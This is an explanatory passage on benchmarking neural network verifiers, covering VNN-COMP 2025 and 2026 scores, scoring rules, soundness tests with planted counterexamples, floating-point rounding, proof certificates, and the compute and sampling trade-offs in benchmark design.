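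The rules have changed several times. The 2021 edition introduced standard file formats and hardware, and the 2022 edition added a standard format for counterexamples and fully automatic evaluation. The penalty for a wrong answer rose after 2022. Since 2024 there has been a regular track for benchmarks that at least half the participants vote for, and an extended track for the rest.

Earlier editions also gave a bonus for speed. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the competition had dropped this bonus by 2025. The 2026 results tables still have a "Fastest" column, but every entry in it is zero.

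A speed bonus gives developers a reason to save seconds that may not matter to any user. Without one, a tool can use its whole time limit without losing points. On one ACAS Xu instance in 2026, nnenum found a proof in 0.99 seconds and NNV in 98.3 seconds, and each earned ten points.

### The 2026 results

The regular track had 24 benchmarks, so the highest possible score was 2,400. The column for wrong answers also includes cases where a verifier claimed a counterexample without providing a valid one.

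| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
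| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances, or 94%. This is not a certified accuracy. More than a third of its correct answers are counterexamples, many of the benchmarks have nothing to do with images, and some proposers had removed the instances that simple methods can settle. The 209 instances it did not solve are less varied. All but ten come from six benchmarks of image classifiers, with 77 from vision transformers alone.

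The α,β-CROWN team also proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, including their time limits. This could have given its verifier an advantage, but the verifier lost points on three of those seven and scored 100 on each of the other 17.

α,β-CROWN lost 17 points in the final ranking through a single wrong answer on a benchmark designed to expose unsound verifiers. It solved the other 59 of the 60 instances, but the error left it with 440 points on the benchmark. Vibecheck solved only 53 but made no mistakes, so its 530 points were the top score, which is scaled to 100 for the ranking. If α,β-CROWN had answered "unknown" on that instance, it would have led Vibecheck by about 93 points in the final ranking instead of 65.

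The top results were similar in 2025, when seven tools competed on 16 regular benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won with 1566.9 of a possible 1,600 points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1430.2 and PyRAT with 1228.4. In both years the winner got about 98% of the maximum, and the organisers concluded that branch and bound with linear bounds on a graphics card works best.

### Vibecheck

The main change in 2026 was Vibecheck, which took second place. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, who also develop nnenum, created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines many known methods, including bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and optimised slopes, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics cards that its developers describe as "maybe new".

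It came within 3% of the score of α,β-CROWN, which builds on years of published research, and it solved over 400 more instances than any other competitor. It did worst on vision transformers and on binarized traffic-sign networks, where it found 22 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 36.

The organisers found no wrong answers among the results of Vibecheck, a verifier written largely by an AI system, and four other tools also had none. This is good evidence that Vibecheck's 1,161 counterexamples are correct, because the organisers could check each one by running the network. It is weaker evidence for its 1,947 proofs. A bug that makes bounds too tight can produce false proofs while making the tool look better, and a false proof goes unnoticed unless someone finds a counterexample.

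### How an attack exposes a false proof

When one tool reports a proof and another reports a counterexample, the organisers check the counterexample. If it is valid, the proof must be wrong; otherwise, the tool that reported the counterexample loses the points. Nobody has to examine the proof, and a weak verifier with a good attack can reveal a strong verifier's mistake.

The check cannot catch a false proof when no attack succeeds, so the false proof earns ten points, just as a valid one would. This happened in 2023 on a benchmark of vision transformers. The proposers had removed nearly every image for which PGD could find an adversarial example, which left few instances that could expose an error. According to Zhou and colleagues, the Marabou verifier reported proofs for 100% of the instances, and these results were later found to be unsound.

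The 2026 edition again used a benchmark of this kind. ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and Vibecheck proved 111. ACT's results may be correct, but it proved only 35 instances on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, where α,β-CROWN proved 127. Ladner and colleagues warn that the vision transformer benchmark may not reveal unsound tools.

ACT's result also lowered the other tools' scores, since it set the maximum for this benchmark. If the organisers had excluded ACT from the benchmark, α,β-CROWN would have scored 100 instead of 61.5, but the final order of the 13 tools would have been the same.

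Comparing two verifiers cannot replace a counterexample, because they may share code. The error that SoundnessBench uncovered in α,β-CROWN also affected NeuralSAT, since both tools computed their bounds with the same library, auto_LiRPA. In one of its modes, NeuralSAT wrongly reported as verified the same nine images that had planted counterexamples, so the agreement between the two tools would have looked like confirmation.

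### Benchmarks with known answers

SoundnessBench avoids the dependence on attacks by planting the counterexamples in advance. Zhou and colleagues start with random inputs of 10 to 75 values and assign each to one of two classes. For half of these inputs they choose a secret point near a corner of the box, where every value has changed by at least 98% of the radius. Training then has two aims that conflict with each other:

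- At the secret point, the wrong class should win, but by no more than about 0.01. A larger lead would make the point easier for an attack to find.
- At the points that PGD finds during training, the correct class should win. The training keeps the last 300 of these points for each input, because a network that learned only from the newest ones would forget the earlier ones.

Of the 260 planted points, 206 were valid counterexamples that no attack could find. They lie in tiny regions that the network misclassifies. On one network with a radius of 0.5, the average distance from a planted point to the nearest correctly classified point was 0.00026. A search has to land almost exactly on such a region, as with the narrow valley in the one-dimensional PGD example, but here it has to do so in 25 dimensions.

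A verifier that "proves" one of these instances must contain an error. The 2023 version of Marabou "proved" 29 of the 30 planted instances on three networks, two of which are vision transformers. Its developers suspect a problem in how it works with an external solver, but the cause is still unknown. Zhou and colleagues mixed in an equal number of ordinary instances so that a developer cannot pass the test by never reporting a proof.

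The α,β-CROWN team adapted Zhou and colleagues' idea of planting counterexamples for the 2026 competition, with 60 instances on two larger networks. In Zhou and colleagues' own tests, verifiers had found few of the planted counterexamples on most types of network. In the competition, α,β-CROWN found 45, Vibecheck 39 and NeuralSAT 13, while CORA found none. NeuralSAT also gave eight wrong answers.

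Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, also has known answers, but its networks need no training. Edoardo Manino generated 50 logical formulas that have a solution and 50 that have none, then translated each into a small ReLU network, much as in the proof that verification is NP-hard. A counterexample exists exactly when the formula has a solution. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, solved all 100. SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers and CORA gave one.

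ACT also tests its computed bounds by running the network on sample inputs and checking whether every neuron's value lies within them. A single value outside its bounds proves that the bounds are wrong, even if the network is robust. This can uncover an error before it leads to a false proof, but only if a sample reaches the faulty part of the range.

### When rounding decides

In 2025 the organisers found that checking a reported counterexample by running the network on it could give different results on different hardware. Because of rounding, a margin of −0.0000003 on a team's graphics card can come out as +0.0000002 on the organisers' machine, which makes the counterexample appear invalid.

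Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two sets of results for 2025. One required the reported input to violate the property exactly on the organisers' machine, while the other allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The choice had a large effect on the number of wrong answers:

| Tool | Wrong answers, no tolerance | Wrong answers, tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
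| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |

With the tolerance, more counterexamples counted as valid, and other tools' proofs on the same instances were scored as errors. Some of those proofs may well have been correct. If the lowest margin in the box is 0.0000005, the network is robust, but the tolerance allows an input with that margin to count as a counterexample. α,β-CROWN won under both rules, while NNV and nnenum swapped places in the ranking.

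In 2026 the organisers stopped allowing such near misses to count against other tools. They now require the input to lie exactly within the allowed region and treat the output more leniently. For a robustness property, where a counterexample needs a margin of zero or less, the rules work as follows:

| Margin on the organisers' machine | Tool that reported the counterexample | Tools that reported a proof |
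|---|---|---|
| Zero or below, e.g. −0.00002 | +10 | −150 |
| Above zero by at most 10⁻⁴, e.g. 0.00005 | +10 | No effect |
| Higher, e.g. 0.0003 | −150 | No effect |

Two contradictory answers can both earn points, as happened on an adaptive cruise control benchmark in the extended track. Of its 50 instances, α,β-CROWN proved 34, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each found counterexamples for 17. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, α,β-CROWN must have proved at least one instance for which Vibecheck had a counterexample, and at least one for which PyRAT did. None of the three tools received a penalty.

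Under the new rules, a wrong answer can also come from a badly recorded counterexample. The clearest case is Agate, whose developer traced many of its 955 wrong answers to a late bug in the code that writes counterexamples to a file. On SafeNLP, where 662 instances have counterexamples, Agate received 661 penalties and no credit for any counterexample.

NeuralSAT's 86 errors on SafeNLP may have a similar cause. Added to its 573 valid counterexamples, they make 659, close to the full 662, which suggests that NeuralSAT found nearly all the counterexamples but recorded some inaccurately. Both annual reports list the same version of NeuralSAT, yet its wrong answers rose from 5 or 17 in 2025 to 94 in 2026. If the listing is correct, stricter checks and different benchmarks are more likely than new bugs to explain the increase. The published totals don't separate false proofs from invalid counterexamples,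 so the number of wrong answers is only a rough guide to how unsound a tool is.

Ladner and colleagues concede that the reference computation also rounds. Fixing the software versions and the processor makes a borderline verdict repeatable, but another correct implementation of the same network could still give a different verdict.

Rounding can also affect proofs, because a verifier's own calculations are inexact. A verifier may compute a lower limit of 0.0000001 when the true limit is just below zero. PyRAT's developers say their tool allows for this when it runs on an ordinary processor. Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network instead of an idealised network with real numbers. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that automated software verification tools can reason about floating-point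 arithmetic and other details of the code.

### Proofs that another program can check

A tool only has to return one word to report a proof, without the kind of evidence that a counterexample provides. Some verifiers also produce a record of the proof, which a separate, much simpler program can check.

The small margin m₁(x) = 0.5 − x + 2·ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1, shows what such a record might contain for branch and bound. It lists the two cases, x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, with a short argument for each. In the first case the ReLU returns x, so the margin is 0.5 + x. A counterexample would need

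0.5 + x ≤ 0 and −x ≤ 0.

Adding the two inequalities gives 0.5 ≤ 0, which is impossible. The second case works the same way with 0.5 − x. The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover the whole box, that each formula matches the network and that the sums are right. It can calculate with exact fractions to avoid rounding errors.

In a real network, the verifier has to search for the right splits and the right multiple of each inequality to add. The checker skips this search but still has to go through every case. For the hard instances that Xu and colleagues timed, the record of a single proof could contain tens of thousands of cases.

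The organisers of the 2025 and 2026 competitions aim to make proof records mandatory in the longer term. Zhou and colleagues point out that each existing system for producing these records works only with a particular verifier. For most other verifiers, planted counterexamples and successful attacks are still the main ways to discover that a reported proof is false.

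## What benchmarking costs and what it leaves out

The longest time a benchmark can take follows from four numbers:

tools × networks × images per network × seconds per image.

For each approach in the comparison by Li and colleagues, 14 networks, 100 images and 60 seconds make 84,000 seconds, or 23.3 hours. If every run lasted its full minute, the 17 deterministic verifiers would take 16.5 days. That covers only CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The whole study took around two and a half months, which is why Li and colleagues didn't test longer limits as well. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255 alone, a larger benchmark would have cost this much:

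| Images per network | Limit | Longest time, one approach | Longest time, 17 verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 s | 23.3 hours | 16.5 days |
| 100 | 600 s | 9.7 days | 165 days |
| 1,000 | 60 s | 9.7 days | 165 days |
| 1,000 | 600 s | 97 days | 4.5 years |

### Worst case and real cost

The actual running time is usually well below the maximum. The 14 networks classified their images correctly in only 597 of 1,400 cases. The others need no verification, and skipping them lowers the maximum for each approach from 23.3 hours to just under 10.

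König, Bosman and colleagues compared five CPU and three GPU verifiers in a much larger study, which used 79 published networks, 100 images for each, nine radii and a limit of one hour per run. König's thesis, *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (2025), includes the study and gives its computing time as about 16 CPU-years and one GPU-year. If every run had lasted an hour, the nine radii would have taken about 30 CPU-years and 22 GPU-years. The GPU total is far below its maximum, probably because the GPU verifiers settled most instances quickly and many other runs stopped early with an error.

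The time limits of all 3,618 instances in the 2026 competition add up to 147.5 hours, so a tool that reaches every limit would run for just over six days. Thirteen such tools would use 80 days of rented machine time. Most tools entered only some of the benchmarks, but Ladner and colleagues still describe the cost of running all submissions on Amazon's cloud service as high. Two companies, SafeIntelligence and MathWorks, paid for the computing in 2026.

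The organisers released their evaluation platform so that teams can install it on their own servers and test their tools under much the same conditions before submitting them, without using the competition's budget. This assumes that every team has a server, and the organisers have asked teams without one to tell them. The release should also make it easier to move the competition away from Amazon later.

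### What 100 images can show

If a verifier certifies a share p of n randomly chosen images, the standard error of that share is

√( p(1 − p) / n ).

A result of 27% on a sample of 100 images has a standard error of 4.4 percentage points, so it is compatible with a result of about 18% to 36% on the full test set. With 1,000 images, the standard error falls to 1.4 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many images.

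With 100 images, a lead of one point is a lead of one image. Such a lead would mean almost nothing if each verifier had its own random sample. Li and colleagues drew one sample and used it for every verifier, which makes the comparison much more precise. An unusually easy sample raises both scores, and the difference between them depends only on the images that one verifier proves and the other doesn't. If b images have a proof only from verifier A and c only from verifier B, A's lead is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of

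√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n.

On the smallest network with certified training, CROWN certified 27% of images and Fast-Lin 25%. If CROWN proved every image that Fast-Lin did, plus two more, the standard error of its lead is 1.4 points. If the two verifiers had been tested on separate samples of images, it would be 6.2 points.

A lead of two images is weak evidence that one verifier is better. If neither were better in general, each image on which they disagree would be equally likely to favour either one, so two disagreements would favour the same verifier half the time. Six disagreements would all favour the same verifier only about 3% of the time.

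PGD accuracy limits how often two verifiers can disagree. On CNN-B with certified training, mixed-integer programming certified 36% and intervals 35%, while PGD accuracy was 39%. Every image with a proof is among the 39 that survived PGD, so at most four were certified only by mixed-integer programming and at most three only by intervals. A difference this small does not show that mixed-integer programming would also lead on other images. Sampling error could not plausibly reverse a larger gap, such as the one on CNN-C with certified training, where intervals certified 38% and CROWN 0%.

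### More images or more seconds

Testing ten times as many images takes as much compute as allowing ten times as many seconds per image, so a fixed compute budget forces a choice between more images and a longer time limit. The better choice depends on what the benchmark should measure. Tool B, the hypothetical complete verifier from the earlier example, proves 38% of the images robust within 60 seconds and 55% within 600. If the goal is to estimate the 55%, a 60-second limit always gives a result that is too low, by 17 points on average, whereas a small sample may give a result that is too high or too low.

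| Maximum time per network | Images | Limit | Shortfall from the limit | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 s | 100 | 60 s | 17 points | 4.9 points | 17.7 points |
| 6,000 s | 10 | 600 s | 0 | 15.7 points | 15.7 points |
| 60,000 s | 1,000 | 60 s | 17 points | 1.5 points | 17.1 points |
| 60,000 s | 100 | 600 s | 0 | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |

The last column is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. Both choices are poor with the smaller budget, but the longer limit is clearly better with the larger one, because more images can't make up for proofs that the shorter limit cuts off. If someone wants to know what the tool can prove in a minute, however, the 17 points are not an error, and the whole budget should go into more images. More images are also the better choice for a fast incomplete verifier whose bounds don't improve with time.

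Under the competition's six-hour cap, a longer time limit per instance also means fewer instances. The traffic-sign benchmark allows 480 seconds per instance, which leaves room for 45 instances. These cover three networks and five radii, so each network is tested on only three images.

Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Tradeoffs in the Empirical Evaluation of Competing Algorithm Designs*, studied a closely related choice in solvers for logic problems and mixed-integer programs. They wanted to find a solver's fastest settings within a fixed computing time. They recorded the running times of 1,000 settings for each of three solvers, with two sets of problems per solver. From these they could work out which setting a smaller test would have picked and how well that setting did on other problems.

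The best time limit and number of problems varied widely. On a set of auction problems, reducing the limit from 5 seconds to 0.5 led to settings worse than the solver's defaults. Hutter and colleagues explain that very short limits favour algorithms that start fast. On most of the other sets, shorter limits gave better results for the same total time because they left time to test more settings. The number of problems mattered most when different settings were best for different problems. On one very mixed set, even a sample of 70 problems led to a setting slightly worse than the default, although the 1,000 settings included a better one.

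A problem can't help rank verifiers or settings if all of them fail on it. In one set, more than 35% of the problems were too hard for any of the settings to solve within 300 seconds, so every run on those problems used the full limit. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, none of the 17 verifiers certified a single image on three of the adversarially trained networks, and those three networks account for more than a fifth of all runs.

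### Verifiers that solve different instances

Neural network verifiers resemble the mixed set, because the best tool varies from instance to instance. König measures this with each tool's marginal contribution, the number of instances that only that tool in the group solves. The table shows the results for ReLU networks at a radius of 0.012, about 3/255. Each dataset has 2,500 instances, and the comparison covers only the five CPU verifiers.

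| Verifier | MNIST: solved | MNIST: solved by no other | CIFAR-10: solved | CIFAR-10: solved by no other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 16 | 841 | 31 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 18 | 76 | 8 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 20 | 400 | 0 |
| Neurify | 871 | 26 | 915 | 119 |
| BaBSB | 358 | 23 | 307 | 0 |

On MNIST, ranking the verifiers by marginal contribution almost reverses their ranking by solved instances. VeriNet solves the most instances, but the other verifiers together solve all but 16 of them. Splitting the time between two verifiers may therefore solve more instances than giving it all to one. With half an hour each, VeriNet and nnenum together solved 1,817 MNIST instances, compared with 1,799 for VeriNet in a full hour. On CIFAR-10, Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963 instances in the same total time, compared with 915 for Neurify alone.

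Part of this variety comes from the software rather than the methods. Neurify stopped with an error on 1,000 of the MNIST instances, mostly because it could not read those networks' image format. On CIFAR-10, each of the five verifiers failed on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 instances for reasons other than time or memory. The memory limit also matters. With 3 GB, nnenum ran out of memory on 746 MNIST instances. With 30 GB it never ran out of memory, but it ran out of time on 667, so it solved only 79 more instances with ten times the memory.

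The verifiers' ranking also depends on the radius on MNIST, but hardly does on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, Marabou does much worse than most of the others at small radii but catches up with or overtakes them at large ones. At a radius of 0.012, it solves 20 instances that no other verifier solves. Over all nine radii, it solves 784 such instances, the most of the five verifiers. A benchmark with one small radius would have made Marabou look dispensable.

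König also compares the two groups of verifiers at equal cost. A cloud machine with a GPU cost 46.9 times as much per hour as a small one without, so an hour on the small machine costs the same as about 77 seconds on the GPU machine. With these time limits, the GPU verifiers were still the cheapest way to settle instances in many cases. Over the nine radii, however, Marabou had the highest marginal contribution of all eight tools on MNIST networks with ReLU neurons. König calls this comparison illustrative because the cloud machines differ from those used in the experiments.

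### Choosing the instances

A uniform random draw, like Li and colleagues' 100 test images, is the only common sampling method whose score directly estimates certified accuracy on the whole test set. However, many of the images drawn may be too easy or too hard to distinguish the verifiers.

A randomly generated benchmark can still be unbalanced. In one competition benchmark, TLL Verify Bench, each property requires a network's single output to stay above or below a random number. About half of the time, the number falls inside the range of possible outputs, so a counterexample always exists. When it falls outside, a counterexample exists for only one of the two directions of the inequality, and the direction is chosen at random, so half of these properties have one. About three quarters of all the properties should therefore have counterexamples, which favours tools with a good attack.

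Benchmark proposers often remove easy images to save time. For the vision transformer benchmark, they dropped every image that a CROWN-like method could prove robust or that PGD could break in 1,000 restarts of 100 steps. Such filtering exaggerates the differences between verifiers. Suppose a network misclassifies 20 of 100 images, PGD breaks 30 more and CROWN proves 25. The filtered benchmark keeps the other 25. If one tool proves ten of these and another proves five, their scores are 40% and 20%. On the full sample, where both can also prove CROWN's 25 images, their certified accuracies are 35% and 30%.

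Sampling by difficulty keeps some easy images but changes their share. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the certified training benchmark, grouped images by how long α,β-CROWN had taken on them and drew two or three from each group. An equally strong tool with different strengths may solve some images on which α,β-CROWN timed out and fail on some that it solved, so the scores depend on which tool's times are used to group the images. Weighting each group by its share of the test set would give only a very rough estimate of certified accuracy. If the fastest group made up 80% of the test images and two were drawn from it, each would count for 40 percentage points.

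### Making easy instances harder

In *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, Li and Nguyen argue that many existing benchmarks have become trivial, while the harder ones often remain unsolvable. Their tool, Relusplitter, takes an existing instance and makes its network harder to verify by turning stable neurons into unstable ones, without changing the function the network computes.

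In an example from *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018), a network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 need splitting, will probably be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that all need splitting.

A single neuron shows how a rewritten network can be harder without behaving differently. Take the margin

m(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.8x, for x between 1 and 3.

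The input of the ReLU is always positive, so the neuron is stable and the margin is simply 0.2x. Its minimum is 0.2, and linear bounds find it exactly. Now replace x inside the ReLU with

2 + ReLU(x − 2) − ReLU(2 − x),

which equals x for every x. The margin is unchanged, but the inputs of the two new neurons range from −1 to 1, so both are unstable. Even with the best slopes, the lower limit on the margin falls to −0.1, and the verifier has to split a neuron to complete the proof. One such change costs one split. A few dozen could make the search tree enormous.

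The harder version computes the same function as the original, so the answer is the same. If someone has already proved the original property, it also holds for the harder version, and a tool that reports a counterexample is wrong. This gives proposers difficult robust instances with known answers, which are otherwise hard to obtain.

In the 2026 competition, the Relusplitter benchmark had 120 instances, made from older ones on aircraft control, MNIST and CIFAR-10. Ladner and colleagues report that the proposers shortened the limits for the originals and allowed three times as long for the rewritten versions. The main bias is that every rewritten instance is hard for the same reason, which favours tools that handle unstable neurons well. A tool could in principle gain an even larger advantage by recognising and removing the added neurons. A high score may therefore be weak evidence of how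 a tool performs on trained networks that are hard for other reasons, such as their depth.

### What the budget excludes

The largest network in Li and colleagues' comparison has about 200,000 neurons and takes images of 32 by 32 pixels. Their conclusion that linear bounds work best on larger networks applies only up to that size. They report that no deterministic verifier for general networks can yet handle networks for ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs. The competition, however, includes one ImageNet classifier, VGGNet16, with 138 million parameters. Its 18 instances take the whole six hours, and some allow only one pixel to change.

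Proposers also shrink networks until verifiers can handle them. The competition's two vision transformers have two and three layers and classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The object detection benchmark replaces most of the original network with a much smaller one. Results on these networks may not hold for the full-sized versions.

Li and colleagues tested the deterministic verifiers only under the ℓ∞ norm, which most of them support. This puts methods such as Op-Norm, which scored zero on all 14 networks, at a disadvantage. They also list a method of the same family that certified 58.4% of CIFAR-10 images under the ℓ2 norm, at a radius of 36/255, on a network trained for it. Op-Norm's zeros therefore don't show that the approach is useless for other norms and suitable networks.

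All 14 networks use ReLU, and the tools can rank differently on networks with other activation functions. König also tested networks that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. On 600 MNIST instances with these networks, VeriNet solved 556 and α,β-CROWN solved 319. On 600 CIFAR-10 instances, VeriNet solved none and α,β-CROWN solved 497.

The 60-second limit mainly weakens the conclusion that complete verifiers are too slow for larger networks, because the benchmark shows this only for runs of up to one minute on a particular machine.

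Few benchmarks have the resources to tune every tool. König ran all verifiers with their default settings, as a user without special knowledge would, while competition teams choose settings to suit the benchmarks. On CIFAR-10 networks with ReLU neurons, α,β-CROWN solved 1,828 of 2,500 instances and BaDNB, an older GPU verifier, solved 2,332, even though α,β-CROWN had won the competition in 2021 and 2022. The difference in settings may explain part of this gap, but α,β-CROWN also stopped with undefined errors on some of the networks.

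Tuning would multiply the running time. Trying ten settings for each of the 17 verifiers, on a separate set of 100 images per network, would take up to 165 days before the comparison could begin. The results of Hutter and colleagues suggest that 100 images might not be enough to find good settings if the best setting differs from image to image. Tuning only a favoured tool would take less time, but any lead it had could then come from the tuning rather than the method.
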